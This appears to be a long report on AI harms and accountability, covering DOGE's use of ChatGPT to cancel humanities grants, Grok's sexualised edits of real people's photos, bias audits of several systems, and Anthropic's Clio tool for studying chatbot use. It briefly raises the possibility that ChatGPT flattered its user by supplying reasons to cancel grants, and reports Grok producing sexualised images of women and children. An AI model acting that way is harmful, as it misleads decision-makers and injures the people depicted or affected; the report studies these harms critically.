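The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds historical research, museum projects and similar work. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. US District Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel. Both worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before.

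Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The NEH's own staff had rated each recent grant's connection to DEI as high, medium, low or none. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as unconnected. Fox pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox also asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation.

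The words "at all" set a very low threshold. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, which experts had already reviewed.

Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT flagged a North Carolina history museum's grant for new heating and air conditioning because better equipment would preserve the collections and so help to give "diverse audiences" access to them (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*). The spreadsheet contained 11 grants for such equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two. McMahon lists other examples, including an edition of the laws of ancient Rome and a whaling exhibition that promised visitors an inclusive experience.

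Two grants for discussions about war and military service show more clearly how the process could discriminate. ChatGPT classed a project on Chinese American veterans as DEI because it would recognise their contributions. It said a project with veterans in West Texas was not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". The government cancelled the first grant, and DOGE did not flag the second as DEI.

Published accounts differ on the numbers. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued, says Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions. Rogelberg reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 out of 1,163, which would be 91 per cent, and that the government kept just 42 grants. McMahon gives 1,057 as the number of grants that the government labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason. Fox's final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings, so ChatGPT may have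 answered yes fewer than 1,057 times. In all, the cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants.

Only some of the discrimination came from ChatGPT. Before first meeting the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The government also cancelled several hundred grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, without ever labelling them as DEI. It would therefore probably have cancelled many of the grants even if Fox had never used ChatGPT. The chatbot sped up the work and made a crude search look like a review by supplying a written reason for each cancellation.

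The cancellations first harmed the scholars and institutions that lost their funding. Some scholars had taken unpaid leave or given up other work because their grants required it. The cancellations also harmed the people whose history the scholars studied, some groups more than others. McMahon found hundreds of explanations that relied solely on a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic. The government appears to have cancelled every grant about Indigenous Americans, while it kept projects on German and British philosophers.

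### Whose decision was it?

The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He testified that some of ChatGPT's explanations made no sense. He had asked DOGE to spare grants where the explanation showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused and sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

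In court, the government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. McMahon rejected this on 7 May 2026, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". McMahon based this on what DOGE's staff did before and after ChatGPT answered. They picked the tool, wrote the question and decided that a connection with DEI would count against a grant. Fox then copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. Fox called them an intermediate step, but the government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. When lawyers asked about particular answers, such as one on a film about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, Fox defended them.

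McMahon compared the government's excuse to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases and blames the chatbot. McMahon also refused to treat ChatGPT's output as the act of an independent party that came between the government and the harm. Hart and Honoré's test gives the same result, because the output was not a free, deliberate and informed act.

The court held that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to the legal site SDNY Blog, McMahon found that no one had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense. But the government would probably have lost even if Fox had checked every answer carefully, because the test itself was unconstitutional, and a more accurate chatbot would only have applied it more consistently.

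The case has limited bearing on the employers' shortlist because the US Constitution restrains governments, not private businesses, and the employers never asked for a ranking by dialect. Still, the argument about attribution seems to apply to employers too. An employer also picks the chatbot, writes the question and acts on the answer, so it would be no more convincing than the government if it blamed the chatbot for rejecting applicants.

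### OpenAI's part in the grants case

OpenAI was not a defendant, so the court did not rule on whether the company had done anything wrong. *Incident 1402* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists OpenAI as the developer and DOGE, Fox and Cavanaugh as the deployers. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the case.

There is no evidence that OpenAI knew what Fox was doing in March 2025. Its computers received the descriptions, but sorting short texts by subject is one of the most ordinary uses of a chatbot. A monitoring system that searched for hateful language or dangerous instructions would not have flagged a question about a museum. To recognize the problem, OpenAI would have needed to know that the person asking worked for the government and would cancel a grant if the answer was yes. This particular use was therefore fully unanticipated,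 although it was easy to foresee that people would use a text classifier to make decisions about other people.

It is harder to say whether ChatGPT made the harm worse. McMahon thought it would be unsurprising if ChatGPT had inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him, but made no finding that it had. The evidence is mixed. ChatGPT gave some very strained reasons for answering yes, but it answered no for nine of the 11 grants for heating and air conditioning. OpenAI could test the suggestion fairly easily by rewording the question and asking it about the same descriptions, and by comparing grants that differ only in the group they concern. ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs published the spreadsheet in March 2026, so anyone can use it.

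If such tests showed that a loaded question reliably produces the answer the user seems to want, OpenAI would have a fault to correct and a reason to warn government customers. If they did not, its connection to the harm would be slight. Under the OECD's scheme, it would only be "directly linked" to the cancellations, through a customer that misused a product that worked much as designed.

The court ordered a remedy only from the government. McMahon told it to withdraw the cancellations, notify every affected recipient in writing, and not cancel the grants again on similar grounds, but did not require it to pay the money immediately. Before the ruling, the museum in North Carolina had recovered about 70 per cent of its award under a termination clause, its director told Rogelberg. Even a complete victory in court came late for a scholar who had spent a year of leave without the grant meant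 to pay for it.

### Grok and sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is available inside his social network, X. In late December 2025, many X users began asking it to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted many of the results in public replies, where anyone could see them, including the person in the photograph.

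Several organisations tried to measure the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that it had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December. It found that just over half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that about 2 per cent showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger.

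The first two estimates differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women and covered fewer days. All three depend on a person or program judging whether an image is sexual and how old the person in it looks. None is a count of victims, since one woman may appear in many images and some images may show people who do not exist. But even the lowest estimate is far too high to attribute to a few determined offenders.

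xAI and X restricted Grok in stages. At first they put the responsibility on users. Musk and X's safety team warned in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The restrictions on Grok itself came later, while authorities in several countries were already acting.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What authorities did |
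|---|---|---|
| 9 January | X limited image-making through Grok's replies to paying subscribers | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing | California's attorney general announced an investigation |
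| 26 January | | The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | | The UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices |
| 17 February | | Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry |

Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X gave assurances. In the European inquiries, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission up to 6 per cent. The Commission set out to establish whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the network in Europe. X cannot answer that question by pointing to what users did, because it concerns the company's own preparation.

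The company took its measures in a poor order. Charging for the feature makes offenders easier to identify, but it doesn't protect a woman whose harasser subscribes, and for several days the company was selling a function that people were using for abuse. In 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to reverse an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Building a reliable filter takes longer than restoring an old version, but X could have switched off image editing while it worked on one. Even with the filter, Reuters reporters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images in most of their tests, including when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

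### The Grok lawsuits and the EU ban

Women have since brought a class action against xAI over the images, and in July 2026 xAI sued a user. A company may reasonably sue someone who deliberately abuses its product, and the users who made these images knew what they were doing. xAI therefore has a better argument for blaming users than the makers of the employers' chatbot would have. But suing individuals cannot do much about millions of images, and winning a case against one user would not show that xAI had taken enough care.

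On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies. Virginia had warned the companies in October that it might sue. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the states' argument that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) adds that the alleged disregard for safety allowed material showing child abuse to spread. According to IANS's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026), the states also accuse the companies of misleading users about Grok's safeguards, and they want financial remedies and court orders. The allegations remain unproven.

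The states' approach has a practical advantage over a private claim, because an attorney general can act on the pattern even when a woman cannot sue because she has never seen the altered picture of herself. Awkwardly, though, the case is about harm to consumers, and some of the people worst affected may never have used Grok.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent ("nudification") or to make child sexual abuse material. EU lawmakers added the ban in the same July amendments that postponed the rules for hiring software. Companies that break it risk the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

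Such a ban is easy to apply to an app built to undress people, but harder to apply to a general chatbot, because its developer can say it was meant for something else. In March 2026 the European Parliament proposed exempting systems that had effective safety measures against these images. For general-purpose models this is a better test than intended purpose, because it depends on what the lab did to prevent the use rather than how it described its product.

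### Was the Grok use unanticipated?

xAI can make a limited case that it was. A company can decide to allow sexual images of invented adults without wanting anyone to undress real people, let alone children. It may also have failed to predict how quickly the practice would spread once people could see each other's requests and copy them. OpenAI made a similar admission about the misuse of GPT-3.

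The evidence against xAI is much stronger. Apps for undressing women in photographs had been notorious since 2019. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter for The Verge found that it made topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. That month, consumer groups urged US authorities to investigate. The two states go further and claim that Grok had a mode built to produce nudity, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

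If the states prove that claim, xAI planned for sexual imagery and could have overlooked only whose bodies people would choose. Even if they don't, a modest search before release would have revealed the danger. When a company combines a tool that makes sexual images with one that edits any photograph on a social network, the abuse of women's photographs is among the most predictable kinds of misuse. xAI can fairly claim, at most, that the number of images surprised it. That might have excused a slow first day or two, but hardly a response that began with warnings to users and didn't address the editing function until the middle of January.

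### Cases that nobody records

People learned about these three cases in ways that would not work for most harms. The ACLU could test Rekognition because anyone could buy access for a few dollars. Journalists and researchers could collect Grok's images because they were public.

The use of ChatGPT on the grants was harder to uncover. The recipients knew they had lost their money, and they belonged to organisations that could afford to sue. Even so, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It handed over about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and these revealed ChatGPT's role. If the recipients had accepted the letters they received, neither they nor OpenAI would have had any reason to connect the cancellations with a chatbot.

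The applicants in the employers' shortlist have none of these advantages, and there is no public collection of rankings to study. A harm of that kind could be common and still leave almost no record. The OECD's *US Judge Rules Use of ChatGPT to Cut Humanities Grants Unconstitutional* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, relies on a news article to classify the grants case, so a harm that no journalist reports is likely to be missing from that monitor as well.

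Nobody can work out from such records how often a system causes harm, because they leave out the many uses that went well. They are also a poor guide to which company is safest. Grok's failures were unusually easy to count because its replies were public, but when someone alters photographs at home with an open-weight model, researchers have nothing to sample. A lab that publishes its own incidents may also look less safe than one that does not.

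The records probably also give a distorted picture of how companies respond. Amazon and X both changed their products while politicians and the press were watching, which is weak evidence of how they handle a complaint that nobody else has seen. A lab that found last year that its chatbot penalized dialect speakers would appear in none of these records, whether it quietly fixed the problem or left it in place.

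## Audits that measured unequal harm and whether it was fixed

An audit can detect harms that leave no public record. The auditor gives a system inputs from different groups, or inputs that are identical except for the group, and measures how much its errors or decisions differ. The ACLU's test of Rekognition on members of Congress was a simple audit. Auditors need access to the product, but they don't have to wait for a victim to complain. To learn whether a company has fixed a fault, someone must report it to the company and then test again. The best-known case concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

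### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified their skin types.

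Microsoft's software classified 93.7 per cent of the faces correctly, but it misclassified 20.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs cannot fully explain this difference, because the South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, and every mistake the software made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini reran the test on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

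| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The new versions also made fewer mistakes overall, so the companies did not have to make them less accurate for other people.

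This follow-up audit comes closest to testing whether publicity leads companies to fix the problem, because it has measurements from before and after, and it includes companies the first audit hadn't named. Two of those, Amazon and Kairos, had results in August 2018 that looked like the named companies' results a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, they should have improved too. Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, so knowing about the problem was apparently not enough to fix it within six months.

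The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from even worse results. The researchers also did not randomly choose which companies to name. A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the follow-up does not prove that the first audit caused the fixes. Publicity is still the most likely explanation, since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates.

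The repair was also narrower than the table suggests. IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, because it excluded answers in which the software was less than 99 per cent confident. The test also measured how well software guesses a person's sex, whereas police use software to match two photographs of the same person. A US government study of 189 programs later found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the program. To collect more varied faces, IBM took photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

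Raman and colleagues cite the follow-up as evidence that well-publicised audits have "occasionally" led companies to change their models. "Occasionally" seems about right, because the conditions for this audit were unusually favourable. It measured one simple task, embarrassed three competitors at once, and found a fault that better training data could largely correct.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

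Outside auditors can usually measure a gap but not explain it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues could do both in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) because a large hospital gave them the algorithm's inputs and scores along with the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

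The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Spending also depends on whether people get care, so someone who cannot take time off work, has no transport or distrusts doctors may cost little and still be very ill. Predicting cost seemed reasonable at first because sick people generally cost more and insurers already have the figures.

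Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient would therefore tend to have a lower expected cost, a lower score and a smaller chance of extra help than an equally ill White patient. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

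The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. An auditor who checked only those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. Making them more accurate would not have helped, because the lower spending on Black patients was real.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A replacement algorithm used in practice would probably raise the share less. When the researchers built their own algorithms, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7 per cent if it predicted chronic illness.

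Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. The doctors saw only the patients the algorithm had sent them, which limited their ability to correct its faulty scores. Companies often offer human review as the safeguard against such scores, as Amazon did with the police.

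After their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which their paper does not name. The company repeated the work on its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

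That figure comes from a test, not from use in hospitals. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the company only hoped to include the improvement in a future version. The study shows that the maker could have removed most of the bias without inventing a new method. It gives no sign that anyone went back to the patients who had missed the programme.

The maker could fix this fault because it had chosen what to predict. With a general chatbot, the user often makes that choice. An employer might ask which applicants most resemble the firm's best-rated staff, and if managers have rated some groups unfairly, the chatbot's shortlist will reflect that unfairness. Obermeyer and colleagues mention supervisors' ratings as a proxy of this kind. A lab cannot correct an employer's question without seeing it, but it could train its model to warn employers about common bad proxies.

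### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in September 2022. OpenAI runs a hosted version and also lets anyone download the model. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 test of the hosted version on 13,140 short clips from research interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

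The researchers looked for hallucinations, meaning text that matches nothing in the recording. They ran the clips through Whisper in April and again in early May, because invented passages usually changed between runs while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. They checked the suspicious transcripts by hand and confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. In one clip, a speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

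Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 per cent of the hallucinations harmful. Some added violence or sexual innuendo, some invented names, relatives or illnesses, and some imitated video presenters or sent readers to websites. A false illness could be dangerous in a medical record, and a false threat in a court transcript could hurt a defendant.

Hallucinations were more common when a larger share of the clip contained no speech, and people with aphasia pause more. Their clips were also about twice as long as the other speakers' (15.5 seconds versus 7.8), which gave Whisper more opportunity to hallucinate. Length may therefore explain part of the difference between the groups, but people with aphasia still get more faulty transcripts, whatever the cause.

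OpenAI improved the hosted service. When the researchers reran the affected clips in December 2023, most of the hallucinations were gone. But in October 2024, Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report in which more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers said Whisper invented text. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce the problem and used researchers' findings in its updates. It had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but hospitals were using products built on it.

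The improvement did not reach copies of Whisper that people had already downloaded. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), most production speech-recognition systems still use Whisper, and developers have trained other models on its transcripts, so its faults can spread to them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings that contained no speech. The fault therefore survived in the downloadable models, although this figure is not comparable with the 1.4 per cent, because nearly all the interview clips contained speech.

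*CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, produced no harmful hallucinations on the recordings that had caused hallucinations in the original audit. It got stuck repeating itself on ten of them, and deleting implausibly short words dealt with that. A patient benefits only if the company that supplies the hospital adopts a repair like this. OpenAI could make that more likely by fixing the official Whisper files, which developers would probably download before a little-known alternative.

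### AI-text detectors and learners of English

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies offered software to detect AI-written text, which teachers could use to catch cheating. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven of these detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

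On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, against 5.2 per cent of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. A teacher who checked a flagged essay with a second detector would therefore often have got the same wrong result.

The likely cause is that detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, so detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI use. People with a limited vocabulary also write predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share that the detectors flagged fell to 11.8 per cent, so a student could avoid a false accusation by having AI revise an essay.

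Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the detectors then flagged 56.7 per cent of them. This is weaker evidence of error, because an AI had in fact rewritten the text. The two groups of writers also differed in more than their first language, and Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study with small samples. But these weaknesses could hardly account for the gap of 56 percentage points between the groups.

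Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published in full in 2019. OpenAI also released its own detector in January 2023 and took it down that July, saying its accuracy was too low.

OpenAI was right to withdraw the tool, which is more than many companies do when a product works badly. But it cited poor overall accuracy, so the withdrawal is not good evidence that it was responding to the unfairness. The withdrawal also could not help students accused on the basis of other companies' detectors. OpenAI did not control those products, but it understood the limits of detection better than most schools did and could keep telling them not to punish anyone based only on a detector's result.

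### Models that screen job applicants

In the largest recent audit of hiring decisions, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that the bias had changed direction. They tested 14 language models released by eight suppliers between May 2023 and April 2026. They started with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to decide whether to offer each applicant a telephone interview.

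OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected applicants with White names for interviews 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. At that rate, 1,000 Black applicants would get about 21 fewer interviews than 1,000 otherwise identical White applicants. An earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points.

No later model significantly favoured White names. Most slightly favoured Black names, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B favoured them by 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women. The largest of those gaps was 5.8 points, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

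Gao and colleagues suggest that labs changed the later stages of training, and that these changes first overcorrected the bias and later brought some models close to neutral. This is plausible, but their comparison includes only one model from before the changes. They report no response from any of the companies, so it is unclear whether the labs were reacting to earlier audits, general criticism or something else. The overcorrection was also not a repair for applicants whom Llama rejected for having White names.

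The average also hides many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, about 15 per cent, although only the names differed. Most of these differences cancelled out because some favoured the White name and others the Black one. A lab could therefore report a small racial gap even if its model's answers often depend on applicants' names.

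These results are only partly reassuring about the employers' shortlist. The models judged one applicant at a time, whereas the employers ask for a ranking, and Kondapally and colleagues found that dialect bias generally increased when models compared texts side by side. Names are also the most familiar way to test for racial bias in hiring, so a lab could train its models to ignore them without reducing the penalty for dialect.

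*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested six models. They scored female candidates lower when a job advertisement used words associated with ambition and independence, and wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed the penalty. The effect was moderate, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the two sets of scores do not overlap. For non-White candidates, advertisements with subtly exclusionary wording had effects of 0.65 to 0.76. But the main cause was a label telling the model the candidate's race or gender. Real applications seldom include such a label, so the penalty may be smaller in practice.

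The two audits used different models, prompts and signs of identity, and any of these could account for the different results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the choice of test can affect the result about as much as the demographic bias the test is supposed to measure. A lab can therefore easily look fair by publishing only the one test it passes. Labs should publish results for several realistic versions of a task, including ranking whole batches of letters, and let outsiders choose some of the tests.

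### How often, and to whom

Even a perfect audit of the employers' chatbot would measure only how much lower it ranks applicants who write in a dialect. Estimating how many interviews they lose would also require knowing how many employers use the chatbot for ranking and how often they follow its advice. Labs can learn something about how many employers use it this way from their own traffic, but usually only the employers know how often they follow the advice.

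Most of the other audits also did not measure actual harm. Koenecke and colleagues used research interviews, so they could not say how many false statements ended up in medical records, or how many a doctor noticed and deleted. Liang and colleagues did not count students who failed a course because of a detector. *Gender Shades* measured mistakes about politicians, who were probably not harmed by them. Obermeyer and colleagues came closest because they had real patients' records, but they still had to simulate who would have qualified under a fairer algorithm.

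Audits are also limited to the groups that are labelled in their test data and large enough to compare. Of the 437 speakers in the Whisper audit, 27 were African American, which is too few for a reliable comparison by race when hallucinations are so rare.

An audit also can't show whether bias kept a particular applicant from getting an interview. In the test of GPT-3.5-turbo, the two applicants in a pair received the same answer about 94 per cent of the time, so most of the people it rejected would also have been rejected under a different name. To find out whether she was one of them, an applicant would need the employer's prompt, the competing letters and the version of the model that ranked them. Labs regularly retire old versions, and after that nobody outside the company can run the test again. A lab could keep retired models available to auditors and courts for a few years, which would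 cost far less than trying to trace everyone affected.

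## How labs study real use to find harms they did not foresee

Auditors have to choose which tasks to test, so audits miss uses that nobody has thought of. A lab that hosts its model can look for such uses directly, because it receives everything people type. But people send the large chatbots millions of messages a day, far more than any staff could read, and many are private.

Labs usually look for harmful use by running classifiers, programs that check each conversation for something the lab has defined in advance, such as instructions for making a weapon. A classifier for political disinformation would not have found the racist role-play that surprised OpenAI's staff in the early days of GPT-3. To find uses it did not foresee, a lab has to sort conversations into groups before it decides what each group represents.

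### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this with conversations from its chatbot, Claude. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out anything private. Clio also records simple features, such as the language and the number of messages.
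2. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. It drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. Another check by a model removes any description that could still identify a person or a small organisation.
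5. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, from broad to narrow. Analysts browse them on a map, which they can colour by another feature, such as how often Claude refused the request.

Nobody has to think of the conversation groups beforehand. One group that emerged from a million conversations was about managing traffic and planning transport routes, and another was about interpreting dreams.

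Anthropic's staff tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, but only 84 per cent when the conversations were about harmful subjects. The staff also tested its privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations. About 10 per cent of the original conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. These are the company's own tests, and a model scored the privacy test, though it was 98 per cent accurate on a separate set of examples.

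Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that a classifier would probably have missed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. The company also used Clio to look for unforeseen risks after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

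Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They often flagged people who wanted help with a CV or job application, perhaps because the personal details made these requests look like attempts to track someone. Probably no one would have written a classifier to look for that mistake. The other safety cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe concern broken rules, not groups whom Claude served badly. A lab could also use a tool like Clio to look for unequal service, for instance by checking whether its model refuses the same kind of request more often in one language than in another.

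### One conversation in 100,000

Rare uses are hard to find because even a good classifier can flag far more irrelevant conversations than relevant ones. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot, and in one of every 100,000 the user asks it to rank job applicants. The lab builds a classifier that catches 95 per cent of these conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 950 of the 1,000 relevant conversations, along with about 1 million irrelevant ones.

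| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rank job applicants | 1,000 | 950 |
| Do something else | 99,999,000 | 999,990 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,000,940 |

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the classifier's flags is correct. Someone who read 200 flagged conversations a day would find a real case about once a week. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one conversation in 105,000.

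The lab could run a second classifier on the flagged conversations. If it were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about one in 12 of the remaining flags would be correct. But two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Both might confuse an employer ranking letters with an applicant asking which of her own drafts is best.

Grouping the flagged conversations would help more, because many of the false flags resemble one another. Anthropic did something similar before the 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations about American politics, Clio grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. In the hiring example, a million flags in groups of about 100 would make 10,000 groups. If the real cases ended up together, around ten groups would consist mostly of employers ranking applicants, and an analyst could find them by reading the group titles. But Clio might instead group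 conversations by type of business, such as florists or garages, which would scatter the real cases.

Without the classifier, the lab would need a great deal of data. A random sample of a million conversations would include only about ten that rank applicants, and Clio would probably drop them or merge them into a larger group about CVs. Studying all 100 million would solve most of this problem. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so the whole set would cost roughly $49,000 at 2024 prices, which a large lab could easily afford. They acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case, but it can find patterns such as a harm spread across thousands of employers.

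### What perfect detection would miss

Suppose the lab finds all 1,000 conversations and flags nothing else. If employers pasted 40 letters into each one, the chatbot has ranked 40,000 people. The lab can no longer call this use unanticipated, but it still doesn't know whether the rankings are fair.

The lab doesn't know the applicants' race or first language unless their letters mention it. It can see that some letters are in non-standard English, and it might find that 60 per cent of those end up in the bottom half of the rankings. The system may be marking those letters down for dialect, or the applicants may have had less experience. The lab also can't see whom the employers interviewed, and some employers may have ignored the rankings.

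The lab can answer part of the question with an experiment. It can invent letters like the ones employers paste in, write each in both standard English and a dialect, and see whether the ranking changes, much as Kondapally and colleagues did with tweets. The lab would learn from records of real use that it needs this test, which it might otherwise never think to run.

### Whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name

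OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this type on real prompts, which tested whether a user's name changed ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15 per cent of chats.

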